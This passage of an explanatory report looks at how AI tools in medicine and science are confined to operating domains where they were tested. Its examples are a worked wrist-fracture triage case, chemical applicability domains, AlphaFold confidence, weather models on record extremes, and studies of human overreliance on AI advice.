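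A confidence score can't show whether the system suits the case. When no one can specify a reliable boundary, Greengrass wants the system to state its limitation, list what the clinician must verify and, if necessary, give no recommendation.

### Confining a general model to narrow uses

A hospital could permit a general-purpose model to do only a few narrow jobs, each tested separately. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* takes this approach to dental systems, rating each function separately by how much the system may do on its own within its validated domain.

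Regulators already clear narrow tools more readily. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026), most cleared products for radiotherapy perform bounded tasks, such as outlining organs on scans, because developers can test these tasks objectively and people can easily supervise them. Outlining tools still have failure regimes. They can fail on unusual anatomy or poor scans, and sometimes draw an organ in the wrong part of the body. Zhu and colleagues suggest requiring physician review when the anatomy is high-risk, confidence is low, or the treatment area and a healthy organ overlap heavily.

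A general model is hard to confine to its operating domain, because a model that can discuss any illness will often do so if a patient asks. An instruction in the prompt does little to prevent this. In Utah, outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the state relies on hard stops to prevent the release of controlled drugs. Ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "this drug is not on the list" whatever the model writes.

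Deciding who qualifies for the narrow use is harder. For a patient with new tiredness, renewing a blood-pressure drug is routine only if the tiredness isn't a sign of heart failure. If the model has to make that judgment, it must still solve an open-ended diagnostic problem before it can start the routine task. LumineticsCore avoids this by sending everyone with eye symptoms to a specialist.

Testing each use separately is also expensive, as is testing each region separately. A new version of the underlying model would put the results for every use in doubt at once.

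The approach is therefore sound for jobs where staff or simple software can check that a case qualifies, and where someone can later determine whether the result was right. It doesn't extend to patients with unexplained complaints.

### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, an authorisation covers a stated intended use. The FDA (2023) cleared EyeArt, another retinal system, as equivalent to earlier devices "for the indications for use stated in the enclosure". The evidence behind the clearance therefore doesn't automatically apply to another camera or group of patients. Ramanathan and Trayanova (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist*, add that clinicians remain responsible for using a cleared tool appropriately.

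The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the reasons for each recommendation. LumineticsCore can't qualify because it analyses images. If a tool does qualify, the FDA may not have checked any operating domain for it, so the hospital has to set one itself.

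Utah's pilot is in an unusual legal position because state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

The same Act allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new application. A hospital can check the FDA's public device records to see whether a supplier has such a plan. The entry for the Topcon NW400 camera is "No".

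The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a list of failure regimes. For high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, Article 13 requires instructions that state the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks. Article 9 requires the provider to identify reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that the Act also requires human oversight that allows effective monitoring and intervention. None of these articles sets a maximum error rate.

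The Act, as adopted in 2024, was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the consolidated text for the date in force.

### A worked example with wrist X-rays

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that looks for fractures in wrist X-rays. The intended use is to clear patients who have no fracture, so that a nurse can send them home without waiting for a doctor to read the image. This use covers adults who injured a wrist in the past week.

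The team first lists what could go wrong. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, recommend a method from radiotherapy that scores each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D), then multiplies the scores:

risk priority number = O · S · D.

In their own example, a scan-reading model of unknown reliability scores 3 · 8 · 10 = 240, while a hardware failure scores 5. The wrist team's invented scores follow.

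| Failure | O | S | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System clears a broken wrist | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |
| Image belongs to another patient | 2 | 7 | 6 | 84 |
| System flags a healthy wrist | 9 | 2 | 1 | 18 |

Missed fractures are the priority. The team decides to phone every cleared patient after ten days, which should reduce D from 9 to 4 and the product to 168. The scores are expert guesses, useful for ranking risks but not for setting an error limit. The team sets that limit separately, requiring 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cleared patients have a fracture. It also decides that the system must clear at least 40% of all patients to be worth using.

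Next, the team chooses features that might mark a failure regime. Radiologists suggest a plaster cast or metal in the image, and a missing or non-standard view. An emergency doctor adds tenderness at the base of the thumb, which can indicate a fracture of a small bone called the scaphoid. These fractures often don't show on the first X-ray. Staff can check for all of these features before the system reads the image.

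The hospital then runs a *silent test*, in which the system processes real patients' images but staff don't see its results and care continues as usual. The retinopathy trial hid the system's diagnoses from clinic staff in the same way. A silent test shows how well the system works with local equipment and patients, at little risk to those patients. According to Zhu and colleagues, Google's retinopathy programme in Thailand failed partly because of local problems, namely low-quality images and fragile infrastructure. A silent test can't show how staff will behave once they see the results.

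The team checks the system's results against follow-up calls and any later scans as well as the radiologist's report, because the radiologist could miss the same scaphoid fractures as the system. Of 2,000 patients, the system would have cleared 1,200.

| Group | Patients | Cleared | Fractures among cleared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender at base of thumb | 250 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% |
| Cast or metal in image | 85 | 50 | 5 | 10.0% |
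| Missing or non-standard view | 165 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| None of these | 1,500 | 900 | 3 | 0.3% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,200 | 24 | 2.0% |

The system as a whole fails the 1% limit. Excluding the first three groups removes 21 of the 24 missed fractures and leaves 75% coverage. The system would still clear 900 of the 2,000 patients, or 45%, which meets the usefulness target.

To certify the smaller domain, the team runs a second silent test on new patients and decides beforehand to allow at most three missed fractures among 773 cleared patients. If the true miss rate is 0.3%, the system has roughly a three in four chance of passing. The system misses two fractures in the test, so it passes.

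The hospital writes the exclusions into its software, which checks the patient's age and the X-ray views and gives no result until a nurse has recorded whether the base of the thumb is tender. Excluded patients, flagged images and images the system can't read go to a doctor during the same visit. Patients with a tender thumb base get a splint and a repeat scan even if the doctor sees no fracture. If the system is down, a doctor reads every image.

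The team also decides in advance what will trigger a retest. If the hospital installs a new X-ray machine or a new version of the model, the team runs another silent test before the system clears anyone. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a precedent in retinopathy screening, where the maker ran a new study at eight sites for a version that uses a handheld camera. If fractures become more common among arriving patients, for instance because a nearby sports clinic starts sending its injuries, the team recalculates the error rate among cleared patients, which can rise even if the system's sensitivity stays the same. A radiologist reads a random sample of cleared images every month, and the hospital suspends the system if missed fractures exceed a limit set before the system clears its first patient.

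## Where do scientific AI tools hold, and how are their limits drawn?

The hospital in the wrist example limited its system by specifying kinds of patients. Scientists often set limits instead by measuring how far a new case is from the model's training data. Chemists have the oldest formal version of this practice.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as its toxicity to fish, from its structure. Regulators can use the prediction when nobody has tested the substance. The usual standard for such models is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004). Under these principles, a model should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm,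 a "defined domain of applicability", suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

The OECD's 2007 guidance defines a model's *applicability domain* as the range of chemical structures and responses in which it predicts with a given reliability. Its simplest example is a model of how strongly alcohols act as narcotics. A researcher who has measured alcohols with two, three, four, six and seven carbon atoms can draw a line through the results and read off the value for pentanol, which has five. Methanol, with one, and octanol, with eight, lie outside the domain. Extending the line beyond the measured range can give wrong predictions. Among the aldehydes, another family of chemicals, toxicity stops following the usual relationship beyond ten carbon atoms because the molecules start to act by a different mechanism.

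Most models use several descriptors, which are numbers that describe a molecule. Checking the range of each one separately can miss gaps, such as a combination of high weight and high solubility that no training chemical had. Many chemists therefore calculate a distance from the centre of the training data. A common measure is *leverage*, which for a model with one descriptor x is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

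where n is the number of training chemicals, xᵢ their descriptor values and x̄ the average of those values. The usual warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors plus one.

The OECD guidance applies this to a model that predicts toxicity to a small fish, the fathead minnow, from how readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid rather than in water. With 86 training chemicals and this single descriptor, the warning level is 6/86, or 0.07. Suppose the descriptor averages 2.5 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A new chemical with a value of 3 has a leverage of 0.01, well below the warning level. One with a value of 6 has a leverage of 0.11, which is above it, so the chemist should distrust the prediction. For any model with one descriptor, the rule flags chemicals more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the average.

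Low leverage doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a simple hydrocarbon chain does not change how the chemical harms fish. But in an ester, a halogen in a particular position makes the molecule react with large molecules in the body, which sharply increases its toxicity. Such a molecule may have ordinary descriptors even though its mechanism is new. Chemists therefore add structural rules, such as a software warning when a molecule contains a fragment that no training chemical had.

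OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators to check whether each substance falls within the model's applicability domain, because even a valid model can give unacceptable predictions. They should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. A narrower domain covers fewer substances, but the framework notes that it generally improves performance. An applicability domain records where a model has relevant data, so someone still has to measure the error rate inside it before calling it safe.

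### The area of applicability on a map

Ecologists face the same problem when they use measurements from a few places to map a whole continent. One global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) included central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data had no samples from either. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed marking the *area of applicability*, where a model's error should on average match its error in testing. They calculate a dissimilarity index for each place on the map:

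1. Put predictors such as rainfall and temperature on a common scale, then multiply each by its importance in the model.
2. Treat these values as coordinates and find the distance, dₖ, from the new place to the most similar training site.
3. Divide it by d̄, the average distance between pairs of training sites, so that DI = dₖ/d̄.

In their example, the new place is 2.46 from its nearest training site, and training sites are 2.29 apart on average. The index is the ratio of these distances, 1.07, so the new place differs more from its closest match than two training sites typically differ from each other.

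The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests a model trained on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for every training site by comparing it only with sites outside the part it was held back with. Their 2020 preprint sets the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), the published method uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values ran from 0.1 to 0.3, the cut-off would be 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a place with an index of 1.07 would be outside it.

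Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea on 972 simulated maps of Europe for which they knew every true value. With the 95th-percentile limit, the error inside the area matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average, and the error outside was considerably higher. The usual measures of uncertainty can miss this increase in error. A random forest's range of predictions may stay just as narrow far from any training data, because its trees can all predict similar values there without data to support them.

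The index measures distance to the nearest training site, so unlike leverage it can detect a gap in the middle of the data. But a single odd training site can make a place look familiar, so the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also calculates how densely the training data surround that place. The index's weights can also be misleading. If soil acidity hardly varied among the training sites, the model may treat it as unimportant even though it is decisive elsewhere. The simulations also used smooth responses to climate, so they are weaker evidence about properties that change abruptly.

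### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely that amino acid's distances to its neighbours will match those in an experimental structure.

AlphaFold tries to forecast a score for each amino acid that measures how accurately it has predicted the distances to that amino acid's neighbours. Each distance is scored by the percentage of four tolerances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, that its error falls within (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If two amino acids are really 10 ångströms apart and the prediction puts them at 11.5, the error of 1.5 is within two of the four tolerances, so that distance scores 50. The amino acid's true score is the average over all its neighbours. A forecast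 above 90 counts as very high confidence and one below 50 as very low.

AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy are informative. When its developers compared predicted and actual accuracy scores for 10,795 protein chains in 2021, the correlation was about 0.76. A biologist can therefore apply selective prediction within a single molecule, relying more on the high-scoring parts and setting the others aside.

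A high score can still mislead because it measures confidence only in local structure. AlphaFold may predict both halves of a protein accurately but place them wrongly relative to each other. A separate output, the predicted aligned error, estimates the error in relative position for each pair of amino acids. Many proteins also switch between shapes, and a confident, accurate prediction of one is little use to someone who needs another. A mutation that stops a protein from folding may barely change its score. Low scores can also be misread as failures, since they often mark stretches that have no fixed shape in nature and so no single correct structure.

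### Binding predictions on unfamiliar molecules

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, the *ligand*, sits in a protein. *Co-folding* models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of the two together. The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests these models on 2,600 experimental structures, grouped by how closely the ligand and its binding pocket resemble earlier examples. *BioEmu2* (2026) counts a predicted ligand position, or *pose*, as a success if it is less than 2 ångströms from the real one and reproduces most of the contacts between ligand and protein.

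*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for the 90 least familiar ligands, those with a similarity below 20 on the benchmark's 0–100 scale. Each model produced 25 poses per ligand.

| Model | Success of the most confident pose | Average success of all 25 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 29% | 26% |
| ESMFold2 | 28% | 25% |
| Protenix | 21% | 22% |
| OpenDDE | 16% | 18% |

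The best model was right for 26 of the 90 ligands (29%). Picking the most confident pose was hardly better than picking one at random, and for two models it was slightly worse. The paper's technique, SoupFold, raised OpenDDE's accuracy to 24% but took no model above 29%. With only 90 ligands, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little, but none of the models is close to reliable here.

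*Pyrite* (2026) also reports that confidence scores from Boltz-2, Protenix and ESMFold2 ranked poses barely better than chance. Its developers have a rival model, which gave them a reason to look for this weakness, but the table above points the same way. Confidence may still help predict which *ligands* a model will get right. Another signal is how closely a model's poses agree, although they can also agree because the model repeats the same mistake. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) examined this signal on 13,396 sets of 25 poses.

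*PoseBusters* (2023) tested an earlier generation of tools and found that deep-learning methods did worse on proteins whose sequences differed more from the training data. Classical methods, which search for a good physical fit, did about equally well across all three groups of sequence similarity, so the unfamiliar proteins were not harder in general. This is evidence that unfamiliar ligands are not simply harder for every method either. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) found that co-folding models generally did better than both kinds of older method but still struggled with new kinds of pose.

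Similarity to the training data is a practical task feature because a chemist can check it before running the model, by comparing the protein's sequence and the ligand's structure with known examples. In the least similar cases, a predicted pose is a hypothesis to test.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Weather forecasters worry about storms stronger than any on record, but nobody can test a model on a storm that hasn't happened. So Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed strong past storms from a model's training data. They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, on different selections of weather from 1979 to 2015, then tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Category 5 is the strongest category, and cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at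 their centre is lower. The researchers counted storms below 970 hectopascals (hPa) as Category 5.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, keeping all strong cyclones | About the same |
| All data with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
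| Strong cyclones in one ocean basin only | Storms in that basin strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

They trained five versions on each selection, to allow for chance in training, and started each forecast from 51 slightly different conditions. The random removal rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause.

The model trained without strong tropical cyclones made a dangerous error when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data: it predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in the output signalled a problem, and the model's accuracy on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong ones was about the same as before.

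The last row of the table shows that FourCastNet could transfer some of what it learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to another. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the version trained on the full data. But deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set and reached equally low pressures, did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from a different process than tropical cyclones do, so their wind and pressure are related differently. A measure of distance from the training data that used only pressure would have classed the tropical storms as familiar.

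### Records in one place and records everywhere

Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to share this limit because they learn in much the same way. Later studies seem at first to give conflicting results on whether they do.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is physics-based, did better than AI models on record-breaking weather. The AI models they tested give a single forecast, but Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and a co-author, Engelke, suspected that probabilistic models, which give many possible forecasts, would have similar trouble.

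In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues call the earlier comparison unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 34°C or 42°C, the model's best forecast is 38°C. If the local record is 40°C, that forecast misses the possible new record even if the model has learned the odds perfectly. A physics-based model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach 42°C.

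They therefore compared probabilistic forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of that year's local heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but WeatherNext 2 still gave more accurate probabilities for records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a scoring method that adjusts for the difference between single forecasts, and also finds that two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, are the most informative in most settings.

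The objection is right about what the models have learned, but a forecaster who has only the single AI forecast will still get too few warnings of record heat. An operating domain therefore has to specify which output people will use.

These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because Wessel and colleagues counted records separately for each place, month and time of day. A record for London in July may be an ordinary afternoon in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models forecast Dubai's extreme rain of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the largest amount in the training data for that region. The models may have learned from similar storms elsewhere, as FourCastNet did from storms in other oceans.

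Newer AI models have improved more at predicting a cyclone's location than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN still underestimated peak winds, and ECMWF's ensemble came closer. A weather agency could reasonably use FGN for a cyclone's path and a physics-based model for its strength.

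Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any storms from training, so nobody yet knows whether the newer models can forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data. An agency could switch to a physics-based model whenever a storm's current strength exceeds that of any similar storm in the training data. That rule would still miss a storm that is weak when the forecast is made but later grows to record strength.

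### Language models analysing scientific data

Language models can work on almost any scientific question, but their training data is so vast that it is hard to measure how far a question lies from it. The kind of analysis a question requires may be a usable substitute for this distance. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDABench, a benchmark built around six kinds of analysis. It has 6,000 questions on synthetic data and 527 on real data, from five fields. The table gives accuracy on the open-ended synthetic questions, both averaged over the models and fields and for GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score.

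| Task | What the model must do | Average | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Summarise measurements | 76% | 95% |
| Inferential | Use a sample to judge a broader claim | 46% | 67% |
| Exploratory | Find patterns worth testing | 36% | 54% |
| Causal | Estimate what an intervention changes | 34% | 53% |
| Mechanistic | Explain the process behind a result | 31% | 47% |
| Predictive | Estimate unknown or future values | 29% | 35% |

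Accuracy depends much more on the type of task than on the scientific field. Average accuracy ranged only from 39% in biology to 47% in environmental science. Scientists know before asking whether a question calls for a summary or a prediction, so task types are candidates for predictable failure regimes. Three models that Shi and colleagues also tested on real data showed broadly the same order of task difficulty. However, GPT-5.4 answered about one in 20 descriptive questions incorrectly, so even the easiest type of task is not yet safe to leave unchecked.

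Shi and colleagues labelled the first mistake in each wrong answer. In predictive tasks, models most often chose or applied the wrong method. In exploratory and mechanistic tasks, they more often misjudged how variables were related, for example by mistaking noise for a pattern. In biology, models tended to use a generic statistical procedure instead of the field's own. Physics had the highest rate of mistakes in matching variables to an equation.

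Stronger models made fewer mistakes about what the question was asking and which variables to use, but they still chose wrong methods and misjudged relationships. Part of this pattern may come from labelling only the first mistake. A weak model that picks the wrong variable gets no label for the wrong method it would have chosen next, so removing early mistakes exposes later ones. A fairer comparison would give every model the right variables and then count its method errors.

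Familiarity also had a large effect. Training on other questions from the benchmark raised a small Llama model's score from 5% to 53%, close to GPT-5.4's 58%. The training and test questions came from the same templates, so the gain may not carry over to a new kind of analysis. The benchmark predates the newest models, whose error rates are probably lower.

### Discovery outside the tested region

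Chemists and mapmakers can measure well how far a new case is from the training data, because they have a list of that data and a modest number of descriptors. Weather forecasters have the past record, but they need physics to decide which past storms count as similar. They often learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they can test ordinary forecasts many thousands of times. They have far fewer extreme events to test on. Even if a model forecast all 20 of the Category 5 cyclones correctly, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 14%.

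When an AI tool excludes a patient, a hospital can send that patient to a doctor, but a scientist looking for something new often has no such alternative because the unfamiliar cases are the ones worth studying. A drug designer who accepted only ligands similar to known ones would lose much of the chance of finding a new kind of drug.

The acceptable error rate outside the domain depends on whether predictions can be checked before anyone acts on them. If a model correctly predicts the poses of unfamiliar ligands 29% of the time, a laboratory that tests its predictions for ten of them can expect about three to be right and seven to be wrong. A coastal town deciding whether to evacuate has to act before it can check the forecast, so it needs a lower error rate.

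When researchers can check a model's predictions, they can also use the distance measures to choose the next experiment. A mapmaker can send a field team to places just outside the area of applicability, add the team's measurements to the training data, and redraw the boundary.

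## Do people rely on a system only where it is safe?

A written operating domain protects nobody until someone applies it to the case in front of them. Where software doesn't do this, users have to recognise that a case lies in a failure regime and then decide not to use the system for it. The share of such cases that they keep away from the system is

P(recognise the region) · P(act on it | recognise the region).

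If these chances are 80% and 75%, users keep out only 60% of the cases they should. The table applies this to the first worked example, where the system is wrong on 2% of 900 ordinary cases and 32% of 100 unusual cases.

| Protection | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Warning that keeps out 60% of unusual cases | 940 | 31 | 3.3% | 41 |
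| Software that blocks all unusual cases | 900 | 18 | 2.0% | 68 |

The map of failures is equally accurate in all three rows. With a warning alone, users would have to keep at least 69% of the unusual cases away from the system to bring the error rate down to 3%.

### Patterns worth teaching

Training might help users recognise failure regimes. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues built a procedure that finds groups of cases on which a model does badly, describes each group in words, and teaches the descriptions to users as rules. After the lessons, people were more accurate at classifying images with a vision model's help, but not at answering MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the second experiment failed.

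They first checked whether the models had any patterns worth teaching. For a group of cases G, they defined two measures:

error share = errors in G / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers in G / right answers in G.

They call the error share "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of cases a system answers. A rule against using the model on G prevents many errors if the error share is high, and loses few right answers if the error ratio is high. A group as broad as "complex problem solving" might have a high error share but make a useless rule, because the model also gets many of those problems right.

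Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right answers) was at least 0.5, which means at least one answer in three was wrong. The unusual cases in the worked example have an error share of 64% but an error ratio of 32/68, or 0.47, so they would narrowly miss the cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that medicine may need a lower cut-off.

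They then sorted the questions in two datasets by their existing labels. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems labelled according to 49 curriculum standards, and MMLU has questions labelled by subject.

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 36.7% |
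| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 (every subject) | 100% |

GPT-3.5 clearly had failure patterns that could be taught, so a lack of patterns doesn't explain the earlier failure. The result for GPT-4o is less encouraging, since a user who avoided its one bad group would still encounter 89% of its errors. Other labels might group more of those errors together. The comparison also excludes one standard because accuracy on it was 0%. That score could indicate the clearest failure regime of all, or it could reflect a problem with the answer key.

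### How well automatic methods recovered the patterns

Users can learn only the patterns that someone has found and described. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four automatic methods could recover the groups they had identified. A language model, o3-mini, rated the best match for each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

| Model and questions | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
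|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

The "direct" method did best in most rows. It shows GPT-4o all the mistakes and asks what they have in common. D5 also shows GPT-4o the questions that the model got right. The other two methods cluster embeddings first, as many slice-discovery tools do. IntegrAI, the method from Mozannar's experiment, never scored above 3.25, even when the researchers also gave it the model's reasoning.

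A score of 3 is low for this purpose. One IntegrAI description with that score, matched to abstract algebra, concerns "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". A student could hardly use it to decide which questions not to give the model. Vague descriptions like this may be one reason the 2023 lessons didn't help. The scores also measure only whether a method found the known patterns, not whether its other descriptions were true, and users would have to learn those too.

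### The teaching experiment

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the MMLU lessons with 20 people, using the questions and automatically generated descriptions from 2023. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because a pilot with paid online workers had produced many careless or confused answers. Each person said whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

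Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting when the model would fail (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. After the lessons, at least one participant still judged only a quarter of the questions correctly.

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
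| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fit no taught pattern | 0% | 63% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lessons made people worse at predicting the model's failures on some subjects. One description correctly told participants that the model does well on sociology. None mentioned moral scenarios, where the model fails, but participants seem to have applied the sociology description to those questions too. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons and on three afterwards.

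The overall gain should also be interpreted with some caution. The researchers had added five questions that fitted no taught pattern, where the right response was to recognise that no description applied. Nobody could be expected to do that before seeing the descriptions. If each person's 20 questions included all five, these alone raised the average by about 16 points, much of the total gain. The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without lessons.

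The study measured foresight, not the joint accuracy of person and model, so it does not overturn Mozannar's result. Stringham and colleagues argue that joint accuracy is the wrong test of teaching, because someone may know that the model is unreliable and still be unable to answer the question. Suppose a model gets 40% of some four-option algebra questions right, and a user knows no algebra. If the user correctly decides not to trust the model and guesses instead, accuracy falls from 40% to 25%. Foresight is a fair measure of what people have learned, but it helps them only if they have a better source of answers.

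Most users get no lessons and have to judge from experience. Stringham and colleagues suggest that one reason for overreliance is that people who have seen a language model write poems or answer intricate questions assume it can also do simple arithmetic. They did not test this, but it fits two findings described earlier: people predicted GPT-4's successes barely better than chance, and language models made errors even on questions that people find easy.

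### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Expertise helps users notice a bad answer, but not reliably. In *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning*, Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave 30 difficult eye cases to ten ophthalmologists, ten trainees and ten senior medical students. The participants worked both alone and in free conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average accuracy was 45% alone and 60% with the model, although a fifth of them did worse with it. Claude scored 70% by itself, so participants working with it missed some cases that it would have got right.

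In 58.6% of the failures, the model offered a wrong idea and the person accepted it. The gain from working with the model was significant on cases that more than 47% of people solved alone, but not on cases that fewer than 30% solved alone. Doctors would most want help with the hardest cases, but there may have been too few of these to detect a small benefit.

A doctor can't look up how many colleagues would solve a case. The closest available sign of difficulty is the doctor's own doubt, and using the model seems to weaken it. Greengrass reports from the same experiment that doctors felt more confident and perceived less effort even when their answer changed from right to wrong. In about a third of cases, the increase in confidence was unjustified. Greengrass also cites a review that found people are most prone to accept automated advice too readily in ambiguous or rare cases and under time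 pressure. Language models also tend to do worse on rare cases, so people may rely on them most in some of the cases where they are least reliable.

AI can still help doctors on average. Of the 87 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that compared people with and without AI, 76 reported positive results. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, had less favorable results because it used a harder comparison. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

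Doctors are often advised to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that they don't accept it blindly. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with US physicians, compared this with showing the AI's opinion first. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 set up to list where its diagnosis agreed and disagreed with theirs. The order made no clear difference to their accuracy, which was 82–85% in the two arrangements, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

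All these figures are averages over many kinds of case, so they can't show whether people relied on the AI only where it was safe. To show that, researchers would have to report how often people accept right and wrong suggestions for each kind of case separately.

### Errors that survive a doctor's review

Many hospitals rely on a doctor to correct AI drafts before anyone uses them, which can work well. A review of dictation tools, *For the record*, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

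Reviewers catch some errors much more easily than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department, where an open-weight model drafted the discharge documents for 58 of the 117 children analysed. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 additions that the record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child will notice an invented finding more easily than a plausible but wrong expansion.

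The trial was small, and assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. The contrast between the two kinds of error is still large, and it shows why the number of edits is a poor measure of safety. Doctors changed 83% of the drafts, so a hospital that counted edited drafts might conclude that they were catching the mistakes.

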